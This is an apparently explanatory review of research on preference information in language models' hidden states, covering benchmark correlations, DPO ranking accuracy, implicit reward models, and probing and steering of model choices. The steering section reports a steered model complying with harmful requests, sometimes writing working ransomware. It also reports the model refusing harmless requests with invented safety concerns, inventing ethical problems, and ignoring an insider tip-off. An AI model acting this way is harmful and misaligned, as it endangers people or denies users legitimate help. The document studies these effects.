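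| Optimality | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.70 |
| Complexity | −0.38 | −0.60 to −0.10 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 | −0.21 to 0.36 |

The last three measures use single-token labels on C4 web text, so they contain nothing from the benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues report p-values but no intervals. One can approximate the intervals with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.76, z is 0.996, and with 47 models the standard error is 0.151. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.70 and 1.29, which convert back to correlations of 0.60 and 0.86. A common correction for rank correlations widens this slightly, to between 0.58 and 0.87.

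If both quantities are roughly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.76 means that, of two models picked at random, the one with more preference information has the higher average score about 78% of the time. The figure for optimality is about 68%.

Conklin and colleagues also examined how much of the information in the hidden states comes from the current token and how much from the tokens just before it. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two:

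I(Z; xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = I(Z; xₜ) + I(Z; xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

The last term is what the preceding token adds once the current one is known. In better-performing models, the current token accounted for a smaller share of the total entropy, and the preceding one to three tokens accounted for larger shares. These findings are not independent, because the shares and an unexplained remainder add up to one. They may also reflect model size, since the current token's share is larger in OLMo2 1B than in OLMo2 7B and 32B. Optimality correlated positively with performance at every window length.

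### What the six benchmarks score

| Benchmark | Content | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each | Expert knowledge and reasoning |
| GPQA | 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Scientific reasoning that a web search can't replace |
| BBH | 23 tasks on which earlier models did worse than average human raters | Logic, algorithms, common sense and reasoning about time |
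| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset | Mathematical problem-solving in several steps |
| MuSR | Stories of around 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | Combining facts from a narrative |
| IFEval | About 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check | Following exact instructions |

None of these benchmarks uses human comparisons of answers, so a clear solution and a confusing one get the same score if both reach the correct option. On IFEval, a condolence letter can pass by meeting the required word count, even if its tone is cold.

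The correlation of 0.76 is between preference information and average benchmark scores, which don't measure how well people like a model's answers. The word "preference" in the measure's name makes this easy to miss. In May 2026, *ArXivIQ*, a newsletter that summarises papers, got both variables wrong when it wrote that closeness to optimal compression predicts "human preference alignment" with that correlation.

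The abstract's claims about benchmarks also vary between versions. The version on the ICLR conference site, titled *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression*, mentions only MMLU-Pro, while the full paper's abstract refers to a wide array of benchmarks. The broader wording is fair for the average score, but optimality did not predict the score on every benchmark.

### The instruction-following result

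When Conklin and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately, optimality predicted performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with IFEval was only 0.07. Preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with IFEval and also predicted performance on the other kinds of benchmark. They conclude that general knowledge and reasoning depend on how well a model compresses its training text, while instruction following depends on preference information, which they say arises in post-training.

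With 47 models, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.39 runs from 0.12 to 0.61, and the one for 0.07 runs from −0.22 to 0.35. Only the first correlation is significant, but this doesn't establish that the two differ. Testing the difference also requires the correlation between optimality and preference information, which the paper's text doesn't give. The p-value for the difference would be about 0.12 if the two measures were uncorrelated and about 0.03 if they correlated at 0.5.

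The paper reports a p-value of 0.004 for the correlation between preference information and IFEval, slightly lower than the 0.007 that the usual formula gives for 47 models. For complexity and the average score, it reports 0.006, while the formula gives 0.008. The calculations may have included a few more models or used another method. Neither possibility would change the results much, but the IFEval result is one of twelve correlations (two measures and six benchmarks), so even a small difference in its p-value could affect whether it stays significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

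The measure of preference information correlates much less strongly with IFEval than with the benchmark average, which is odd because IFEval is the benchmark closest to what post-training on preferences is supposed to improve. Some of the gap arises because averaging cancels noise in the individual scores. But if the six benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.6, a correlation of 0.76 with their average would imply an average correlation of about 0.62 with the individual benchmarks. IFEval's correlation would then be well below the others. This suggests that preference information tracks general competence more closely than instruction following, although the interval for IFEval is too wide to be sure.

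### Why 47 models are fewer than they seem

The intervals above assume that the 47 models are independent, which they are not. Models in a family usually share an architecture, much of their training text and a post-training recipe. If one developer has both good training text and a recipe that raises preference information, every model it releases adds another point to the same trend.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the families are equally large, with about eight models each, and any two models from the same family correlate at 0.5 on both preference information and average score. The variance of the estimated correlation is then larger by a factor of about

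1 + (7.8 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 2.7

so the 47 models carry about as much evidence as 17 independent ones. The interval for 0.76 widens to between 0.44 and 0.91. For the IFEval correlation of 0.39, it runs from −0.11 to 0.73 and includes zero. The similarity of 0.5 is only an assumption, but the calculation suggests that the main correlation would survive a reasonable allowance for shared families and that the IFEval correlation might not.

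Shared families could also hide the direction of the relationship within each family. For example, every model in family A could have more preference information and higher scores than every model in family B, while within each family the models with more preference information score lower. Pooling the families could still give a strong positive correlation, which would mislead a developer trying to improve a model in one family.

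If the relationship came entirely from differences between families, there would effectively be only six data points, one per family, and a Spearman correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual threshold. Plotting each family separately would show how much of the trend holds within families.

### Model size and post-training as common causes

Larger models generally do better on benchmarks, and they may also separate chosen from rejected answers more clearly. Conklin and colleagues therefore calculated partial Spearman correlations as well, with parameter count as the covariate. They print these above their plots, but in the text they discuss only the ordinary correlations. For preference information p, average score a and parameter count s, the partial correlation is

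ρ(p, a | s) = [ρ(p, a) − ρ(p, s) ρ(a, s)] / √[(1 − ρ(p, s)²)(1 − ρ(a, s)²)]

The partial correlation controlling for parameter count depends heavily on how strongly parameter count correlates with the other two variables. If both of those correlations were 0.5, the 0.76 would fall only to 0.68. At 0.7 it would fall to 0.53, and at 0.8 to 0.33. To account for the whole relationship, both would have to be about 0.87, since 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76.

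Parameter count is also a poor measure of a model's overall strength. Pythia 6.9B and OLMo2 7B are nearly the same size, but Pythia was trained on only about 7% as much text and performs much worse. Adjusting for size doesn't account for this performance gap, so any difference in the models' preference information would still appear to predict it. A better adjustment would include the amount of training text and the release date, because developers' data and methods have improved over time.

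Post-training is another possible common cause, especially for IFEval. Post-trained Llama and Gemma 3 models have more preference information than their pre-trained versions, and post-training also teaches models to follow instructions. A sample with both kinds of model would therefore show a correlation between preference information and IFEval even if neither affected the other. Optimality would barely differ between the two kinds if, as Conklin and colleagues believe, post-training hardly changes how a model compresses web text. That would produce the pattern they found, with a positive correlation for preference information and almost none for optimality.

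Post-trained status would need a correlation of only about 0.62 with both preference information and IFEval to account for the 0.39 correlation between them, which is quite plausible in a sample that mixes base and post-trained models. It is much less likely to explain the 0.76 correlation on its own. The paper's text doesn't give the number of post-trained models among the 47. Repeating the analysis on those models alone would show whether each correlation remains when post-trained status doesn't vary.

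Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, makes a stronger claim than these correlations support. The article, based on an interview with Conklin and Hosking, reports that some smaller models do unusually well because post-training gave them rich information about good answers. A positive partial correlation would show that, among models of similar size, those with more preference information tend to score higher. Attributing the higher scores to post-training would require comparing the same small models before and after it, and showing that those that gained the most preference information also improved the most.

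### Correct answers in the preference data

The most likely explanation for much of the 0.76 is that the Tulu preference labels partly record which answer is correct. Suppose a pair contains two solutions to a mathematics problem, one with a mistake in its second line. A model that can solve the problem may represent everything after the mistake differently from a sound argument, while a weaker model represents both solutions as ordinary algebra. The stronger model would then have more preference information because it is better at mathematics. Preference information would partly measure competence from hidden states, so it would correlate with other competence tests.

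In an appendix on the individual benchmarks, Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that preference information's ability to predict mathematics, reasoning and factuality "may largely reflect the makeup of the preference data used", because the preferred answers in Tulu also tend to be more relevant or more correct. In the main text, they interpret the 0.76 correlation as a sign that it matters exactly which information survives compression.

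This explanation is in some tension with how the measure works. Soft entropy averages over all the tokens, so a wrong number at the end of a long solution hardly affects it. Correctness would have to show up across many tokens, either because mistakes come early or because correct and incorrect answers also differ in style. If they differ in style, the measure may partly detect signs of a careful or capable writer. A strong model could be good at detecting those signs, since they help it predict how the text continues.

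Stronger models may also separate many kinds of text more clearly, not just preferred answers from rejected ones. One could test this by using the estimator to measure how much information each of the 47 models has about an answer's language or topic. If information about topic predicted benchmark scores as well as preference information does, the 0.76 would have little to do with preferences.

Some models may also have trained on Tulu or similar data. Several researchers worked on both Tulu and OLMo2, and developers widely share open preference datasets. A model that has trained on a pair of answers could separate them better than it would separate a new pair. This could raise the correlation with benchmark scores only if the models with the most exposure also tended to be the strongest, for example because their developers put more work into post-training. If exposure were unrelated to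 strength, it would add noise and weaken the correlation.

A less likely explanation is that the models' hidden states differ in how tightly they cluster around a common direction. Such differences should raise or lower preference information and complexity together, but better-performing models had more preference information and less complexity. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two measurements used different text.

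### Choosing checkpoints with the measure

Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measures during training. A developer might stop pre-training once the model no longer gets closer to the optimal-compression line, or choose the checkpoint with the best compression or the highest proportion of preference information. The measures are attractive because they take little compute, needing only one pass through the data and no generated answers. Processing 10,000 samples each from C4 and Tulu took from about 10 minutes on two H100 GPUs to about 70 minutes on eight, depending on the model's size, or between 0.3 and 9.3 GPU-hours per model.

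They have not tested any of these uses but say they plan to. The 47-model correlation only weakly supports them, because checkpoints from one training run differ far less than models from six families. If the relationship between preference information and performance were the same among checkpoints, with the same scatter, but preference information varied only a quarter as much, the correlation would fall from 0.76 to about 0.28. Of two checkpoints, the one with more preference information would then perform better about 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

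A developer following the stopping rule would stop training OLMo2 1B early, because the model drifts away from the line for much of its training. Stopping early would be a mistake if the model kept getting better at tasks, but Conklin and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the intermediate checkpoints that would show whether it did.

Sinha and colleagues' experiments show a risk in choosing models this way. A developer selecting on probe accuracy would have chosen KTO every time, although it never raised the MT-Bench score. Probe accuracy and preference information are different measures, so selecting on soft entropy might not have the same problem, but a developer would want to see that tested before skipping the benchmarks.

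Bhatia argues for examining representations because 100 candidate models with identical benchmark scores may still differ in quality, and a developer can't tell which are better from the scores alone. A model may also score well because benchmark questions leaked into its training data. Conklin calls behaviour "a bad proxy" for whether a model has learned something. But the evidence for preference information is its correlation with benchmark scores, and leaked questions would distort that correlation as much as they distort the scores. To help choose among the 100 candidates, the measure would have to predict something the benchmarks miss, such as performance on new tasks or users' judgements.

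### Later work with the estimator

There seems to be no published replication of the 47-model comparison. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) later uses the soft-entropy estimator on a different kind of model, which builds solutions to combinatorial problems step by step. It applies the estimator separately to the encoder, which represents the problem, and the decoder, which constructs the solution, and averages over layers as Conklin and colleagues do. Its soft entropy measures how widely the hidden states spread across directions, not how much information they carry about a preference label, so the paper doesn't test the relationship with performance. It does show that other researchers find the estimator practical.

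Bhatia reports that Conklin and Hosking are now applying the same approach to post-training. If they measure the same model after each stage, their work could help rule out many of the alternative explanations above, which arise because the models being compared differ in too many ways.

### A more decisive comparison

A better study would measure how preference information and performance change within model families instead of how they differ between families. It could use families whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Anything that stays fixed within a family, such as its architecture or pre-training text, could then no longer create a correlation on its own. Because the stages themselves would still differ, the study should also include runs that start from the same checkpoint and vary only the preference data or the training method.

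The two answers in each preference pair would need to be similar in length and either both right or both wrong. Mathematics problems with known solutions would supply some of these pairs, and people could choose the clearer of two correct explanations. The pairs should also be newer than the models, so that none of the models could have trained on them. Researchers would average hidden states over the answers alone, because including the prompt that both answers share would dilute the estimate.

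For the outcome, people would compare each checkpoint's own answers with those of a fixed opponent, without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts should come from a different source than the preference pairs. One could then fit

Δwin rate = a + b · Δpreference information + c · Δbenchmark score

with a separate constant a for each family. The coefficient b shows whether a gain in preference information goes with a gain in win rate when competence changes by the same amount. If b were clearly positive on Tulu pairs but close to zero on pairs with matched correctness, the original correlation would mostly reflect competence. A positive b on the matched pairs would be the first good evidence from this measure about the answers people actually prefer. Repeating the fit with information about topic in place of preference information would show whether the label matters.

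The study would need about 47 independent pairs of changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between the two. Successive stages of one training run are not independent, so six model families would probably not be enough.

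## From readable preferences to choices and answers

Researchers need tests within a single model to show whether its preference information affects what it writes, because comparing 47 models can't show this. One such test is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Preference training often fails to make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one, even though a model writes by sampling from its probabilities.

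### Ranking accuracy and the DPO loss

A model's ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one:

π(y_c | x) ≥ π(y_r | x)

This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference model's. In the exercise example with β = 1, DPO lowers the loss on the pair from 0.69 to 0.31 and gives the chosen list the higher implicit reward. But the model still gives the rejected sentence a higher probability, 0.60 against 0.40, so it ranks the pair wrongly.

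Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how far the loss has to fall before the ranking changes. Let c be the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected answer, log(π_ref(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)). The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

L_DPO ≤ −log σ(βc)

For the exercise pair, the reference model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so c is log 4 and the loss has to fall to 0.22 to reverse the ranking. Most answers are much longer, and small differences per token multiply. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and the reference model gives each token of the rejected answer 1.1 times the probability of its counterpart in the chosen one. The rejected answer is then about 190 million times as probable. With β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to 0.14 to reverse the ranking, or to 0.005 if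 the factor were 1.3.

In practice, training rarely gets that far. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. When validation loss reached its lowest point in a typical Pythia run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the margin widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

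Chat models released in 2023 and early 2024 also had low ranking accuracy. On AlpacaFarm, Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO ranked 40 to 42% of pairs correctly. Length explains part of this, because a model tends to give a longer answer a lower total probability, while raters often choose the longer answer. Adjusting for length raised the four scores to 53 or 54%, still close to chance. Chen and colleagues also report that most preference-trained models score below 60% on common datasets. One of those datasets is UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order. Guessing would do this about 4% of the time.

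They compared these scores with what perfect training would achieve. If a proportion α of raters prefer the chosen answer, the exact solution has

π_opt(y_c | x) / π_opt(y_r | x) = [π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

Over a range of values for β, the median length-adjusted ideal accuracy was 73% for Gemma and 97 or 98% for the other three models. Training evidently stops far from the exact solution. The size of the gap is less certain because the formula depends on α, the level of agreement among people in general, which can't be established from a small group of raters who all agree. When the raters all agreed, the researchers set α slightly below 1, which can make the ideal model reverse even a very lopsided ranking.

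A model with better ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily write better answers. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues had a GPT-4-based judge compare the model's own answers to 500 prompts with a baseline's. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving, but the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin between preferred and rejected answers too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

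### When both answers become less probable

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the conditions under which DPO makes both answers in a pair less probable. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which are the directions in weight space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_c − g_r, so to a first approximation

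change in log π(y_c | x) ∝ ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

change in log π(y_r | x) ∝ g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²

If g_c is (1, 0) and g_r is (2, 1), the changes are −1 and −3, so both answers lose probability. For both to lose probability, the two gradients must point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient must be longer. The directions are likely to be similar when the two answers share most of their wording.

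Subtracting the second change from the first gives ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the chosen answer's probability never falls relative to the rejected one's. Jian and colleagues claim the same guarantee for the difference between the two probabilities, but it holds only for their ratio. In the example, if the chosen answer has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.05, the chosen answer loses twice as much probability as the rejected one, so the difference shrinks.

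When training lowers the total probability of the two answers in a pair, the probability of other answers must rise. Jian and colleagues asked a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They then trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the answer to which the model had originally given the highest probability. Training made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. The experiment covers only one question and one small model, but it shows why scores on the training pairs can fail to reflect a change in what the model writes.

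### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of an answer, while an implicit reward model computes it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, and then compared them.

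A simplified case shows why explicit and implicit reward models can generalise differently. Suppose training can't change the hidden states, and every answer is a single token, with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected. The gap between the two implicit rewards depends only on the logits for "Yes" and "No", because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same constant. Training therefore changes only the output weights for those two tokens. The logits for unseen answers such as "Sure" and "Never" stay the same, so their log-probabilities shift equally and their implicit rewards remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% in this setting. An explicit reward model can still rank "Sure" above "Never" if the hidden state after "Sure" resembles the one after "Yes".

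With longer answers, an implicit reward model can rank the wrong answer higher instead of scoring the two equally. Raising a token's probability lowers the probabilities of alternative tokens, which paraphrases often use. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models using four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, so they almost always favoured disagreement.

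The researchers then used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
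| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The largest gap was on RewardBench mathematics, where the implicit models fell to chance. But among the models trained on chat, the implicit ones did better on mathematics and code by about ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. So reading a score from hidden states doesn't always generalise better.

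These accuracies also can't substitute for scores on RewardBench 2, the newer version of the benchmark. On a question with one right answer and three wrong ones, a reward model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 75% of the time would rank it first only about 42% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. Some researchers had attributed the weakness of these models to having to do both, which might make recognition harder to learn. But an implicit reward model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer,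 the trained model's chance could still be only about one in 45 million.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. After training, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model used its implicit reward to tell valid routes from invalid ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the Pythia model never wrote a valid route when asked, even for networks in its training data.

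A model may represent two wordings of a good answer similarly even if training it on one does not make the other more probable. The evidence is indirect because Razin and colleagues trained the explicit and implicit reward models separately. A more direct test would use paraphrased pairs to compare a probe on a DPO-trained model's hidden states with the same model's implicit reward.

### Comparing activations with known feedback

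In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how faithfully a model's activations reflect the feedback it was trained on. They define a learned feedback pattern as an activation pattern that the model acquires during preference training and that improves its performance on the training task.

In one of their tasks, a model completed film reviews and earned a reward calculated from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The formula added up the ratings of the words, divided the total by 5 and limited the result to between −10 and 10. The researchers therefore knew the exact reward for any text, which is unknown for ordinary preference data. They also trained models with DPO on HH-RLHF and on a dataset that rewards toxic answers.

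To estimate the feedback implicit in the activations, they wrote sentences in sets of three, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They passed activations from the five most-changed MLP layers through sparse autoencoders, then measured how far the positive and negative versions were from the neutral one, giving the negative version's distance a minus sign. They trained a probe to predict these signed distances and compared the estimates with the VADER ratings.

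A distance can't be negative, so the researchers added the minus sign based on their own knowledge of which word is negative. Agreement about whether a word is good or bad is therefore partly built into the measurement, and agreement about how good or bad it is would be more informative. A model also needs to distinguish "great" from "awful" to predict ordinary text, so the pattern could have existed before the model was trained on the feedback. Attributing the pattern to the feedback requires taking the same measurement before that training. The definition also requires that the pattern improve performance, which can be tested by altering the pattern and checking the model's output.

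### Turning a model's choices into utilities

Gilg and colleagues altered a model's activations and studied the model's own choices rather than human labels. They gave it two tasks at a time, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it completed.

They collected choices over 6,000 tasks, including everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From these they estimated a utility for each task, a number that summarises how readily the model chooses it. They used Thurstone's model, which treats a task's appeal on each occasion as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses task i over task j is then

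P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If two tasks have utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the first about 84% of the time.

A linear probe then predicted the utilities from the hidden state at the end of each task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. When the researchers trained the probe without a whole topic and tested it on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. In both models, the probe beat the text-encoder baseline.

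These correlations look far stronger than the roughly 60% accuracy of probes on HH-RLHF, but the problems are very different. A utility summarises many choices, which averages out noise, and the tasks range from harmless questions to requests for help with fraud. An HH-RLHF label records one person's choice between two replies to the same conversation.

The probe's direction also separated true statements from false ones without further training, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. A direction that predicts task choices can therefore overlap with other things a model represents, just as preference labels overlap with correctness.

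### How the probe responds to a change of persona

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's score changes when the model's choices change, which it wouldn't if the probe detected only fixed properties of a task. They asked the model to play different personas, including an "evil" one that enjoys causing harm.

The test paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics and supplied an answer that carried out each request. In Gemma with no persona, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text-encoder probe, which read the same conversations, scored the harmful versions 3.23 points lower with no persona and 1.01 points lower under the evil persona, so the reversal is hard to explain by the wording alone. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the supplied answer.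 At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it.

The assistant's probe also partly predicted other personas' choices. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a probe that simply reproduced the assistant's preferences would have correlated weakly and negatively with the evil persona's. The probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.24. This is evidence of some shared representation, although it accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The probe tracked smaller changes more closely. When a prompt said "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

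A probe may transfer less well to a persona that comes from training. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to behave as a sadist, the original assistant's probe gave predictions that correlated at −0.10 with the fine-tuned model's utilities, while a new probe trained on that model reached 0.71. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the original model's probe transferred to all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the correlation between the original model's utilities and each character's would suggest.

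### Steering choices with the probe's direction

A correlation can't show that the probe's direction influences choices. Steering tests this by keeping the prompt the same and changing the hidden states directly:

h′ = h + c · m · u

Here u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of hidden states at that layer, and c sets the strength. Gilg and colleagues added this vector at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other.

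At layer 23 of Gemma, changing c from −0.06 to +0.06 raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. These values of c change the hidden states by at most about 6% of their average length. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector reliably made the model less likely to choose a task, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose one, perhaps because those tasks already had high utilities.

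The test used 150 pairs, each in both orders. It wasn't fully independent of the earlier tuning, because 38 pairs included a task from the set the researchers had used to pick the layer. They also settled on the range of c after seeing results. Neither problem could plausibly produce a swing from 0.01 to 0.99, but the measured swing may be somewhat too large.

Steering barely worked on Qwen. At the layer where the probe predicted utilities best, with a correlation of 0.95, steering moved the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times harder didn't help much. This pilot covered only ten pairs and six layers, so another layer or method might have worked. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector. Still, this is a clear example of information that a probe can read very accurately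 but that has little influence on choice when researchers alter it in the usual way.

When steering works, it shows that later layers respond to the direction. But the added vector may create hidden states that no ordinary text would produce, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

### Exchanging and removing activations

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one real prompt into another, so it doesn't need an artificial vector. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders. If the model picks the same task each time, the position it chooses changes with the order. They copied the hidden states at the end of the user's message from one prompt into the other and checked whether the choice changed.

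Copying them at every layer changed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. The effect of copying them at a single layer was near zero up to layer 24, above half from layer 28 to 34, and near zero again at layer 35. The state at that token therefore influences the choice in the middle of the network but not later, although a probe can still read the utilities in the later layers. A probe's accuracy at one layer doesn't show whether the model has yet to use the information or has already used it.

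A smaller follow-up experiment tested what the copied states contain. In prompts with the same two tasks, copying changed 84% of choices. Renaming the options from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered the rate only to 75%, but replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. Gilg and colleagues infer that the states carry some information about both the chosen task and its position, though they call this evidence tentative.

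The researchers also removed the probe's direction from every token's hidden state. This left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where steering had worked best, which suggests that the choices don't depend on that direction alone. Other directions probably carry enough of the same information. A new probe trained after the removal predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, though not on new ones.

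In the control for this experiment, removing a random direction left only 75 to 96% of choices unchanged, so it altered more choices than removing the probe's direction did. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 dimensions, and a random direction accounts on average for less than 0.02% of a vector's squared length. Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing a random direction can disturb directions the model uses, but it is surprising that such a small change would alter up to a quarter of choices. Until this is explained, the removal experiment is weaker evidence than the steering and patching experiments.

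### Side effects of steering

Steering along one direction can change behaviours other than the one being studied. When the researchers steered Gemma at all tokens while it answered requests, a strength of +0.05 raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and some answers included working ransomware. At −0.05, compliance fell from 100% to 70% for harmless requests and to 35% for sensitive ones. The model often justified these refusals with made-up safety concerns.

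Steering also changed how the model interpreted documents. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Adding the vector to the tokens that reveal the problem made the model less likely to point it out. In a harmless version of the scenario, subtracting the vector from the matching passage made the model report nonexistent ethical problems in 49% of trials. When the researchers steered a neutral passage instead, false reports fell to 2%, so the effect depended on the content of the steered passage.

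Stronger steering made more of the open-ended answers incoherent. A judge model rated at most 4% of them incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, 11% at +0.07, and 97% at +0.10.

Side effects like these make it harder to improve answers by steering. A vector that makes a model refuse less often could increase the model's votes on a site like LMArena, where refusals are unpopular, without making its explanations clearer or more accurate. It could also make the model help with requests it should refuse.

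### Steering towards answers that people prefer

None of the experiments above steers a model along a direction learned from human preference labels and then has people judge what the model writes. Gilg and colleagues' direction comes from the model's own choices between tasks, and a model may prefer a task it does badly. Maiya and colleagues removed a probe's direction from models acting as judges, but measured the models' verdicts on existing answers. Yang and colleagues changed a model's activations, but scored what it wrote only for toxicity.

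In a direct test, researchers would train a probe on human preference pairs and add its direction to the model's activations, at several strengths, as the model writes. People would then compare the steered answers with unsteered ones without knowing which is which. Repeating the comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much an arbitrary change of that size affects people's choices. The researchers would also need to record answer length, formatting, refusals and factual errors, because a change in any of these could affect how often people prefer the steered answers.
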